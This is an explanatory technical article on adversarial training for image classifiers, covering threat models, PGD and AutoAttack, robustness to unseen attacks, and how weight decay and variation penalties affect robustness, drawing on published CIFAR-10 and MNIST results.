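# Weight-norm and variation penalties in adversarial training, and robustness to attacks not used in training

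## How can a network resist one attack and fail against another?

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to withstand deliberate tampering with its inputs. During training, an algorithm alters each input, within set limits, to make the network's error as large as possible, and the network learns from the altered input. The method works fairly well against the kind of alteration used in training, but often works badly against other kinds, and sometimes hardly at all. Researchers have therefore tried adding a penalty to the training loss (the number that training reduces), based on either the size of the network's weights or how much an attacker can change its outputs. They hope the protection will then extend to other kinds of alteration. To judge whether such a penalty helps, readers need to know what an attacker may do, how adversarial training responds, and how researchers measure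 success.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

Most of this work concerns image classifiers. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest logit. An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, though a person would still see the same thing.

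The threat model defines what "slightly" means. It is the set of altered images that an attacker may produce from a given original. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) write the usual version as all valid images z whose distance from the original x is at most ε. The changes allowed by ε, the attacker's budget, depend on how distance is measured. For example, an attacker might add (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) to a toy image with four pixel values between 0 and 1.

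| Norm | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | the largest change to any one value | 0.04 |
| ℓ2 | the square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.05 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 0.07 |
| ℓ0 | the number of values changed | 2 |

An ℓ∞ limit allows a small change to every input value, while an ℓ0 limit allows changes of any size to a few values. ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits fall in between.

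On real images these sets differ a great deal, and neither contains the other. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. A common ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, about 0.031. An attacker who changes every number by that amount makes a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well beyond the common ℓ2 limit of 0.5. An attacker with that ℓ2 limit can change a single number by 0.5, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ limit allows.

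### Adversarial training, and one step of PGD

The standard form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They write it as one optimisation nested inside another:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss, S for the set of changes the threat model permits, and E for the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change.

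Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss. For an ℓ∞ limit each step is

new x = Π( current x + α · sign(∇L) )

where ∇L, the gradient, gives for each pixel value the direction in which the loss rises, α is the step size, and Π (the projection) pulls any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge. Suppose a pixel value was originally 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The attack started from a random point and has by now pushed the value to 107. If the gradient there is positive, the step takes it to 109. That exceeds the limit of 108, so the projection sets it to 108. All 3,072 values move in this way at once, and then the algorithm computes a fresh gradient.

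Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps per image when they trained on CIFAR-10. The outer step then follows ordinary training, computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered image and adjusting the weights to reduce that loss. Their network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, against 95.2% for the same architecture after normal training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, it classified 45.8% correctly.

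They also tried other search methods within the same ℓ∞ limit and got similar results, such as 46.8% under an attack with a different loss function. From such results they conjectured that a network which resists PGD resists any attack that relies on gradients. But the conjecture only concerns different ways of searching S. The formula above includes only images in S, so a low loss there guarantees nothing about images outside it.

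### Why protection need not carry over

Learning to ignore small ℓ∞ changes does not always make a network robust to other kinds of change. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) gives a simple setting in which it cannot. The task is to predict a label that is either +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label. Many weak features are each very noisy and only slightly correlated with the label, but together they are informative.

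Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.02 in the direction of the label, so that their sum averages 200. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.04 has little effect on a classifier that relies on the strong feature, because moving a value of 1 by 0.04 does not change its sign. An ℓ1 attack with a budget of 2 can change that feature from +1 to −1. If the classifier relies on the sum of the weak features instead, the ℓ1 attack can shift the sum by at most 2, which is negligible compared with 200. But the ℓ∞ attack can shift all 10,000 features by 0.04 each, which moves the average sum from 200 to −200.

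Tramèr and Boneh prove that, with these budgets, any classifier's error averaged over the two attacks is at least one half, so none does better than always giving the same answer. They prove a similar, slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ changes paired with small rotations and shifts. They do not claim that the impossibility extends to real images, which are much richer than this toy distribution. The conflict was milder on real data, where networks that they trained against several attacks at once usually made 5 to 10% more errors than networks trained for each attack alone. The mechanism is still plausible: which features are reliable depends on the attacker, and adversarial training pushes the network towards those that are reliable under the training attack.

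### Attacks that do not fit the norms

Several attacks that researchers use as tests change an image in ways that an ℓp distance describes poorly.

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes StAdv, an attack that moves pixels instead of changing their values. StAdv computes a flow field, which specifies where in the original image each pixel of the new image gets its colour. The attack's objective penalises neighbouring pixels for moving differently, so the result looks like a gentle warp. The paper's motivating example is an image shifted by one pixel, which looks the same to a person but has a large ℓ2 distance from the original. Against a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, StAdv succeeded on 49% of attempts, while two pixel-value attacks succeeded on 21% and 23%.

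ReColorAdv (often shortened to ReColor), from Laidlaw and Feizi's *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), uses a single function to change every colour in an image, so if one patch of a certain red becomes lighter, every patch of that red does. Because the change is uniform, it can be larger than a pixel-by-pixel change without being noticed. The usual limit is 0.06 along each axis of CIELUV, a colour space in which distances roughly match perceived differences, after each axis is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

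Perceptual attacks are meant to cover every change a person would overlook. They commonly measure visible difference with LPIPS, which passes both images through a neural network and takes the ℓ2 distance between the normalised activations of its layers. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) built two attacks with an LPIPS budget. Perceptual PGD (PPGD) steps and projects much as ordinary PGD does. The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) instead subtracts a penalty from its objective whenever the image exceeds the budget. In their study with human viewers, LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed the various attacks.

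Recent experiments on CIFAR-10 mostly use the same attack budgets. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) uses 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2, 0.05 for StAdv and 0.06 for ReColor, which makes its results easier to compare with those of other papers.

### AutoAttack

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, since a better search of the same set of allowed perturbations might have succeeded. PGD can fail because its fixed step size suits the network poorly, or because the network is so confident that the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss shrinks almost to zero. Croce and Hein divided the logits of one published defence by a constant. This didn't change the network's predictions, but PGD, which had been useless against the original, now found far more adversarial examples. A penalty that changes the scale of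 the logits could likewise affect whether PGD succeeds, even if it doesn't change the network's robustness.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack has become the standard test for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The other two are FAB and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. An image counts as safe only if it survives all four. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it found lower robustness than the papers had reported. They present it as a minimum test. A perfect attacker might succeed where all four attacks fail, so an AutoAttack figure is an upper estimate of the network's robustness.

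### Clean, robust and union accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under a stated attack. Union accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every attack on a stated list, as if the attacker could pick the most damaging one for each image.

Union accuracy can be much lower than accuracy under any single attack. Suppose a network classifies ten images correctly before any attack. Attack A succeeds on images 1, 2, 3 and 4, and attack B on images 4, 5, 6 and 7, so robust accuracy is 60% under each attack and 60% on average. Only images 8, 9 and 10 are classified correctly under both attacks, so union accuracy is 30%. It would be 60% if both attacks succeeded on the same four images, and 20% if they succeeded on entirely different ones.

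Laidlaw and colleagues measured all of this on CIFAR-10 for networks with the same architecture, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 1. Each row shows a separate network, and the figures are percentages of test images.

| Training attack | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | ReColor | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
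| ℓ2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| ReColor | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 |

This table is safer to read down the columns than along the rows. Figures along a row depend on how large each attack's budget is, and the ℓ2 budget of 1 is twice the common one. Within a column, the attack stays the same and only the training differs. Under StAdv, for example, the network trained on StAdv keeps 53.9% accuracy and the one trained on ℓ∞ keeps 4.8%. Some protection carries over between ℓ∞ and ℓ2, but almost none does between StAdv and the pixel-value attacks.

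Union accuracy is also limited because it lets the attacker choose among attacks but not combine them. Laidlaw and Feizi attacked a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Its accuracy was 59.2% under ReColor, 53.6% under ℓ∞ changes and 26.6% under StAdv, but only 5.7% when they applied all three to the same image.

### Two senses of "unseen"

Papers call an attack unseen, or unforeseen, in two senses. In the looser sense, the attack only has to differ from the training attack. ReColor is unseen in this sense for the ℓ∞ network in the table, and the network does better against it (54.5%) than against the attack it trained on (49.0%), so an unseen attack may just be a weak one.

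Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, define "unforeseen" more strictly. They call a test-time attacker unforeseen only if the set T(x) of altered images it can produce from an image x contains all of S(x), the set the training attack can produce, and other images too. After ℓ∞ training at 8/255, an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 12/255 is unforeseen. So is an attacker that can use the union of the ℓ∞ and StAdv sets, but one limited to StAdv is not.

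In the strict sense, robust accuracy under T can never be higher than under the training attack S. An image counts as correct under T only if the network classifies every member of T(x) correctly. Since T(x) includes every member of S(x), the same image also counts as correct under S. The loss under T is at least as large as the loss under S, because the maximum over a set is at least as large as the maximum over any of its subsets.

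This argument assumes a perfect search. In practice, an attack on the larger set may miss an adversarial example that an attack on the smaller set found, so measured robust accuracy could be higher for the larger set. Dai et al. avoid this problem by counting an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under both the new attack and the training attack. Adding StAdv to the ℓ∞ training attack in this way lowered one standard adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from about 47% to about 4%.

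The choice of definition also affects how strong a result is as evidence. A network trained on a very broad set may do well against many narrower attacks that are new to it by name, although that set already contained most of them. The strict definition excludes such cases, but it also excludes the common case in which two sets merely overlap. Dai and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, drop the requirement that one set contain the other.

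## What do weight-norm and variation penalties measure?

A penalty is a term added to the training loss to keep some other number small while the model fits the labels. Researchers have tried penalizing several different numbers.

| Penalty | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty | ½‖w‖² | half the sum of the squared weights |
| Total variation of the loss | E‖∇ₓL‖ | how steeply the loss rises as the image changes |
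| Variation regularisation (VR) | E max ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ | the greatest logit distance between two altered versions of an image |
| Adversarial ℓ2 regularisation (ALR) | E max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ | the greatest logit distance between an altered image and the original |

In these formulas, w is the network's weights, h(x) is its logits on image x, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The maxima are over S(x), the set of images that the training attack can produce from x. Training adds λ times the penalty to the loss, where λ is the penalty strength, so the weight penalty usually appears as (λ/2)‖w‖².

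Dai and colleagues, who introduced VR in 2022, add it to the ordinary adversarial training loss:

average over the data of [ max L(x′) + λ max ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

The two maxima are found separately, so the pair of images whose logits are furthest apart need not include the image with the highest loss. Neither VR nor ALR uses the correct label, so both penalize any change in the logits, including a change towards the right answer.

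VR is never smaller than ALR, because the original image x belongs to S(x) and so can be one member of the pair. It is also never more than twice ALR, because the distance from h(x′) to h(x″) is at most the distance from h(x′) to h(x) plus the distance from h(x) to h(x″). Dai and colleagues give this argument in their 2025 paper, which introduced ALR. If an attacker can raise a single output by up to 1 but cannot lower it, both penalties equal 1. If the attacker can also lower it by up to 1, VR is 2 and ALR is still 1.

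### Weight decay and the ℓ2 penalty

Weight decay originally meant multiplying every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step. Under plain gradient descent, with learning rate α, this has the same effect as the weight penalty. The gradient of (λ/2)‖w‖² is λw, so a step on the penalised loss is

new w = w − α(∇L + λw) = (1 − αλ)w − α∇L

where ∇L is now the gradient with respect to the weights. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, each step removes 0.005% of every weight.

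Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that an L2 penalty and weight decay differ under adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. Suppose two weights both equal 1, and their gradients have typically been about 10 and 0.1. The penalty adds the same λ to both gradients, but Adam divides it by about 10 and 0.1 respectively, so the penalty shrinks the second weight about a hundred times faster. Weight decay shrinks both by the same fraction. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no single λ makes the penalty reproduce weight decay, and their variant of Adam, AdamW, applies the decay as a separate step. In their image-classification experiments, AdamW reduced test error by a relative 15%.

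*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out that the equivalence also fails for gradient descent with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous ones. Momentum is common in adversarial training. Dai and colleagues, for instance, trained their 2025 networks with momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. Their comparisons therefore show only what a logit penalty adds to a network that already has some weight decay.

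### Two misleading names

"Total variation" has an older meaning in image processing, where it is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels in a picture. A row of pixel values 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 has a total variation of 0.7, and a noisier row with the same ends, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.9, has a total variation of 1.1. Denoising methods, which don't involve a classifier, reduce this number to remove speckle.

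The total variation of the loss uses the same formula as the total variation of a picture, but applies it to a different function. A picture's gradient describes how brightness changes from one position to the next, while the loss gradient describes how the loss changes from one whole image to a slightly different one. The variation in VR is instead a distance between logits, so a picture full of sharp edges can have a low VR if the network's logits for it hardly change under attack.

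The ℓ2 in "adversarial ℓ2 regularisation" (ALR) refers to the straight-line distance between two lists of logits. Despite the name, ALR is not a penalty on the weights, nor is it limited to ℓ2 attacks. Dai and colleagues also compute it for attacks such as StAdv and ReColor, by running the attack's usual search with that distance in place of the classification loss.

Like ALR, TRADES pulls the network's clean and attacked outputs together, but it uses KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If an attack raises all ten logits by 3, the probabilities stay the same and the KL divergence is zero, but ALR comes to about 9.5. ALR therefore penalises some changes to the logits that cannot affect any prediction.

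### A linear example

We can compute the penalties by hand for a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier takes an image x with two pixel values and has a single output h(x) = w·x, with w = (3, 4). The predicted label is the sign of the output.

A change δ to the image moves the output by w·δ, where w = (3, 4). If the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the best change is (0.06, 0.08), which points along w and moves the output by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5. In general, the largest movement under an ℓ2 budget is the budget times the ℓ2 norm of w, here 0.1 × 5. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker can change both values by 0.1, which moves the output by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, or the budget times the ℓ1 norm of w. ALR equals the largest movement in each case. The attacker can move the output equally far in the opposite direction, so VR is twice as large.

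| | w = (3, 4) | w = (1.5, 2) | w = (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½‖w‖² | 12.5 | 3.125 | 12.5 |
| VR over the ℓ2 set | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| VR over the ℓ∞ set | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| ALR over the ℓ2 set | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| ALR over the ℓ∞ set | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

The last column shows that the weight penalty has the same value for (5, 0) as for (3, 4), although an ℓ∞ attacker can move the output less when all the weight is on one pixel. VR and ALR reflect this difference because their definitions include the set of changes the attacker can make. The weight penalty does not depend on the attack, so it does not favour the training attack over others, but it also has the same value for two classifiers that differ only in their exposure to ℓ∞ changes.

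### Lowering a penalty by rescaling

The middle column comes from halving both weights. VR and ALR fall by half, and the weight penalty falls by three quarters. But halving the output never changes its sign, so the classifier gives every image the same label as before. Attacks are no harder either, because the distance from each image to the nearest image with an output of zero stays the same. For example, the image (0, 1) has an output of 4 and an ℓ2 distance of 4/5 = 0.8. After the halving, its output is 2 and the distance is still 2/2.5 = 0.8.

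An image's protection from attack depends on the size of its output relative to how fast the output can change. *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) uses a version of this for deep networks, taken from earlier work, that is based on the Lipschitz constant, the greatest ratio of change in output to change in input anywhere. A successful attack must be at least as large as the gap between the correct logit and the next largest, divided by twice the Lipschitz constant. Rescaling the logits multiplies the gap and the constant by the same number, so the guarantee does not change.

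The penalties can still be useful, because the rest of the loss discourages shrinking the weights. Suppose the image (0, 1) has the label +1 and the loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−output)). The worst ℓ2 change lowers the output from 4 to 3.5, which gives a loss of 0.03. With halved weights, the attacked output is 1.75 and the loss is 0.16. Halving the weights therefore raises the loss by 0.13 and lowers VR by 0.5. At λ = 0.1, the penalty falls by only 0.05, so halving the weights makes the training objective worse on this image. At λ = 0.5, the penalty falls by 0.25, so halving them improves the objective without making the classifier any more robust. A network trained with a strong penalty may have low VR partly because its logits are small, so its VR needs to be read together with its robust accuracy, or at least with the gaps between its logits.

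The total variation of the loss responds to rescaling differently. Finlay and colleagues note that, by the chain rule, the loss gradient is the gradient of the logits multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. When the network is confident and right, that difference is close to zero. At the image (0, 1), the loss gradient for w = (3, 4) has an ℓ2 norm of 0.09. Halving the weights makes the classifier less confident and raises the norm to 0.30, while doubling them reduces it to about 0.003. At a point on the boundary, where the classifier is undecided, halving the weights halves the norm, from 2.5 to 1.25. So for images that a network already classifies well, training can lower this penalty by making the weights larger. The resulting small gradients can also cause PGD to fail.

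In networks with several layers, the weight penalty can also fall without any change in the outputs. For example, networks that compute 1 × max(0, 4x) and 2 × max(0, 2x) have the same outputs, but their squared weights sum to 17 and 8. VR and ALR on the logits are identical for the two networks because both penalties depend only on the outputs. This would not hold if h were an earlier layer, since a network could then halve its features and double its final layer's weights, which would halve the measured variation without changing the outputs.

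Small weights limit how far the logits can move, but only loosely. If the activation functions do not amplify changes, a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the norms of its layers' weight matrices. For the networks that Finlay and colleagues studied, this product lay between 10¹² and 10²³. The largest gradient they measured on CIFAR-10 test images, for an undefended 34-layer network, was 13.7. That gradient is only a lower bound on the true constant, but it is so far below the upper bound that reducing the weight norm may leave the actual movement of the logits almost anywhere below the upper bound.

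### Adversarial training already contains a penalty

Finlay and colleagues also showed that adversarial training penalises the total variation of the loss, even when nobody adds a penalty to it. The argument replaces the loss near an image by a straight-line approximation. Write g for the gradient ∇ₓL at x. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·g

The attacker wants δ·g to be as large as possible. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the best choice is to change every pixel value by ε in the direction of its gradient. Each value then adds ε|gᵢ|, and together they add ε‖g‖₁. Under an ℓ2 budget the best change points along g and adds ε‖g‖₂. Averaging over the data gives

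E[ max L(x + δ) ] ≈ E[L(x)] + ε E‖∇ₓL(x)‖

with the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ attacks and the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 attacks. The left side is the adversarial training loss. The right side is the ordinary loss plus the total variation of the loss, and the attack budget ε plays the part of the penalty strength.

The error in this approximation is of order ε², so it is accurate for small budgets. Finlay and colleagues state it for single-step attacks. In practice, at budgets such as 8/255, the further steps of PGD raise the loss above what one step reaches, which would not happen if the gradient were constant throughout the attacker's set. At those budgets, the gradient at the original image is therefore only a rough guide to the worst loss nearby.

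Even so, the formula suggests that a logit penalty could add regularization on images that the network classifies correctly with high confidence. The penalty built into adversarial training acts on the loss gradient, which almost vanishes on those images. VR and ALR still apply there, because they measure how much the logits move without multiplying that movement by the network's error.

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, later found that no approximation is necessary when there are two classes and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average loss under attack is then exactly the ordinary error plus ε times a quantity they call a nonlocal perimeter. This added term is the share of the data that the classifier gets right but that lies within ε of the decision boundary. If a classifier gets 100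 of 1,000 images wrong, and another 150 are right but within ε of the boundary, its error under attack is 10% + 15% = 25%.

Halving the weights in the linear example leaves this perimeter unchanged because the boundary does not move, so the perimeter avoids the rescaling problem. But gradient descent cannot train on it directly, because a loss that takes only the values 0 and 1 has no useful slope. Bungert and colleagues therefore also give a version for classifiers with outputs anywhere between 0 and 1. Its penalty is the furthest an attacker can move the output from its clean value towards the wrong class. ALR is similar, but it works on logits and counts movement in every direction.

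The result holds for any way of measuring distance, but each choice gives a different perimeter. For example, a classifier can have few images that a small ℓ∞ change would move across its boundary, but many that a small warp would. The theorem also concerns the best classifier among all possible ways of dividing up the images, which a particular network may not be able to represent and training may not find. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) reports that García Trillos and colleagues extended the equivalence to more than two classes.

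In linear regression, the link between robustness and a penalty on the weights is exact. Bungert and colleagues recall that the worst squared error over a certain family of shifts in the data equals (RMSE + c‖w‖)², where RMSE is the ordinary root-mean-square error and c‖w‖ is a multiple of a norm of the weights. The norm is ℓ2 for ℓ2 shifts and ℓ1 for ℓ∞ shifts, as in the example with w = (3, 4). Weight decay always uses the squared ℓ2 norm, so at best it approximates the penalty for ℓ2 shifts.

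### Average and maximum gradients

The total variation of the loss is an average, so a few very steep images can hide in it. Finlay and colleagues added a second penalty on the largest gradient norm, which they call Lipschitz regularisation. Their full training loss is

E[L] + ε E‖∇ₓL‖ + λ max‖∇ₓL‖

Suppose four images have gradient norms of 1, 1, 1 and 5, so the average is 2 and the maximum is 5. To first order, an attack with a budget of 0.1 raises the average loss by 0.2 and the loss on the fourth image by 0.5. Now suppose training can reduce the four norms by a total of 2. If the whole reduction goes to the fourth image, the norms become 1, 1, 1 and 3. If it is split equally among the other three, the norms become 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 5. The average is 1.5 in both cases, so a penalty on the average is the same for both. A penalty on the maximum falls only in the first case, because reducing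 the three smaller norms doesn't change the maximum.

In principle the maximum gives a stronger guarantee, because a Lipschitz constant limits how much an attack can raise the loss on any image. But Finlay and colleagues can only take the maximum over the images in the current training batch, and that maximum can be far below the true constant.

*Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) reports both the mean and the maximum loss gradient on CIFAR-10 test images. Adding the maximum penalty to ℓ2 adversarial training reduced the maximum from 32.1 to 4.1, but the mean only from 0.59 to 0.55. Robust accuracy at a small ℓ2 distance of 0.1 rose by one percentage point, so removing the extreme gradients did little for the typical image. Another network, trained with a larger attack budget, had a mean of 1.19 and a maximum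 of 32.0 but was more robust. The median distance needed to fool it was 0.48, compared with 0.31 for the network with the smaller gradients. The less robust network could have had smaller loss gradients simply because it was more confident.

### Early results with gradient penalties

These experiments predate AutoAttack and are now mainly of historical value. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with single-step attacks and tested it with PGD. Some of their networks also had an extra layer that applies tanh to the logits, which stops them from growing very large. The figures below are percentages of test images, except for the median ℓ2 distance needed to fool the network.

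| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2, 0.1 | ℓ2, 1.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Median ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.9 | 46.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.09 |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 96.4 | 86.5 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.30 |
| with maximum penalty | 95.9 | 87.5 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.31 |
| with tanh layer | 96.2 | 87.3 | 12.8 | 37.6 | 0.61 |
| with both | 95.9 | 87.9 | 21.4 | 36.2 | 0.56 |

The network in the last row combines all the defences, but most of its advantage over plain adversarial training comes from the tanh layer. Without that layer, the maximum penalty made almost no difference to accuracy under any attack and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. With it, the penalty raised accuracy at the large ℓ2 distance and slightly lowered it against ℓ∞ changes. Since all the adversarial training in the table used ℓ2 attacks, the ℓ∞ column is a rough early test of an unseen attack, and the penalty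 gave no consistent benefit there. On two other architectures, again without the tanh layer, the penalty raised ℓ∞ accuracy from 0.9% to 12.3% on one and lowered it from 18.9% to 16.9% on the other.

The large gains from the tanh layer are also somewhat doubtful. The training attack changed each image by an ℓ2 distance of only 0.01, a fiftieth of the common budget. A tanh layer also flattens large logits, which shrinks the gradients that PGD follows. PGD may therefore have missed adversarial examples that a better attack would have found.

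The paper with Calder used a larger training budget of 0.1 and no tanh layer. Its network reached 94.6% clean accuracy, 62.8% under ℓ2 changes of about 0.39, and only 8.4% under ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. The ℓ∞-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had reached 45.8% under ℓ∞ changes of the same size. Finlay and colleagues estimated that Mądry's network had roughly 10% accuracy at the same ℓ2 distance of about 0.39, which would make their own network far more robust to ℓ2 attacks. That estimate is hard to reconcile with later measurements by Laidlaw and colleagues, whose ℓ∞-trained network still had 19.2% accuracy at the larger ℓ2 distance of 1.

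*L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (Seck, Loosli and Canu, 2019) penalises the gradients of the network's outputs instead of its loss, because penalising the loss gradient has little effect once the network classifies an image well. "Double backpropagation" is an older name for penalising the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which requires a second pass of gradient computation. Seck and colleagues trained three small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and used a single-step ℓ∞ attack for both training and testing.

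Adding the penalty to adversarial training at λ = 10 gave mixed results. At the largest attack budget, 0.3, robust accuracy rose from 95.7% to 97.6% on one network and from 95.5% to 96.6% on another, but fell from 98.7% to 97.8% on the third. At smaller budgets the differences were mostly within the spread between repeated runs. Clean accuracy hardly changed. A test of several strengths on one of the networks showed a clear optimum:

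| λ | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy (%) | 95.5 | 96.6 | 97.3 | 96.9 | 96.7 | 94.7 |

In the runs with adversarial training, Seck and colleagues replaced their stated penalty with a substitute to save computing time. The stated penalty adds up the absolute gradients of all the outputs, while the substitute sums the gradients over the classes and then takes the absolute value. If changing a pixel raises one class's output at a rate of 3 and lowers another's at the same rate, the stated penalty is 6 and the substitute is 0. Attacks change predictions by raising one class's output while lowering another's, so these runs may understate what the stated penalty could do. They also don't test whether the penalty helps against unseen attacks, because the test attack was the same as the training attack.

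## What does weight decay do to clean accuracy and to robustness against the training attack?

Most adversarial training includes some weight decay, but for years papers used different amounts. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, listed the settings of 21 published methods for CIFAR-10. Nine used a strength of 2×10⁻⁴, eight used 5×10⁻⁴ and four used 1×10⁻⁴. In some experiments, these small differences change robust accuracy by more than the new methods themselves did.

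In all the results below, the test attack has the same threat model as the training attack (usually ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255), so the results don't show whether weight decay helps against unseen attacks. Because most of the scores date from 2020 to 2022, the comparisons within each study matter more than the scores themselves.

### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training, overfitting affects robust accuracy in particular. The network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images, while its accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls. Researchers call this robust overfitting.

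Robust accuracy can be much higher on training images than on test images. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026; not the group behind StAdv) cite a CIFAR-10 network in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* with nearly 100% robust accuracy on its training images and 47% on test images. Later methods narrowed the gap, with about 80% on training images and 60% on test images.

Longer training can lower robust accuracy. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) varied the number of epochs, or passes through the training images. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47.25% with 50 epochs, 50.80% with 200 and 50.16% with 400. With 500,000 additional images, labelled by another classifier, robust accuracy fell from 58.41% with 400 epochs to 56.98% with 800, while clean accuracy rose slightly from 90.93% to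 91.09%.

Those figures understate the fall within a run, because Gowal and colleagues used early stopping. They checked robust accuracy on held-out images during training and kept the weights from the point where it was highest. Early stopping is the simplest remedy for robust overfitting, but it does not change how the network learns.

Weight decay is an older, general remedy for overfitting. A network that memorises a training image resembling images of another class must change its output sharply over a short distance, which tends to require large weights. Penalising the weights discourages such memorisation, so the network should rely more on patterns that many images share.

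Xiao and colleagues give a theoretical version of this argument for adversarial training. They study the robust generalisation gap, which is the average loss under attack on new images minus the average loss under attack on the training images. They limit this gap through a quantity called Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. For fully connected networks, they prove that the complexity under attack is at most a constant times

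(B + ε) · h · √(l log l) · M₁M₂…M_l / √n

where B is the largest size of an input, ε the attack budget, h the width of the network, l the number of layers and n the number of training images. Each M is a limit on the norm of one layer's weights. This form holds for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, and ℓ∞ attacks add a factor that depends on the number of pixel values.

The proof is difficult because the worst altered image depends on the network, so two networks generally have to be compared on different inputs. Xiao and colleagues show that for any two networks there is a single altered image on which their ordinary losses differ by at least as much as their losses under attack. They can then compare the networks on that one image, and in the rest of the proof they count how many meaningfully different weight settings the norm limits allow.

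The norms are the only quantities in the formula that training can change, and they have a large effect on the bound because they are multiplied together. Halving the norm of every layer in a ten-layer network divides the bound by 1,024, whereas halving the bound with more data takes four times as many images. Xiao and colleagues also prove that, for some data and activation functions, the complexity grows in proportion to the product of the norms. But they accept that the complexity is large for practical networks, and they use the bound to compare networks, not to predict the size of the gap.

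### Too little decay and too much

In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022) tracked robust accuracy and loss over 200 epochs of training at different weight decay strengths. They trained WRN-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the standard width, on CIFAR-10 and held out a tenth of the training images for validation.

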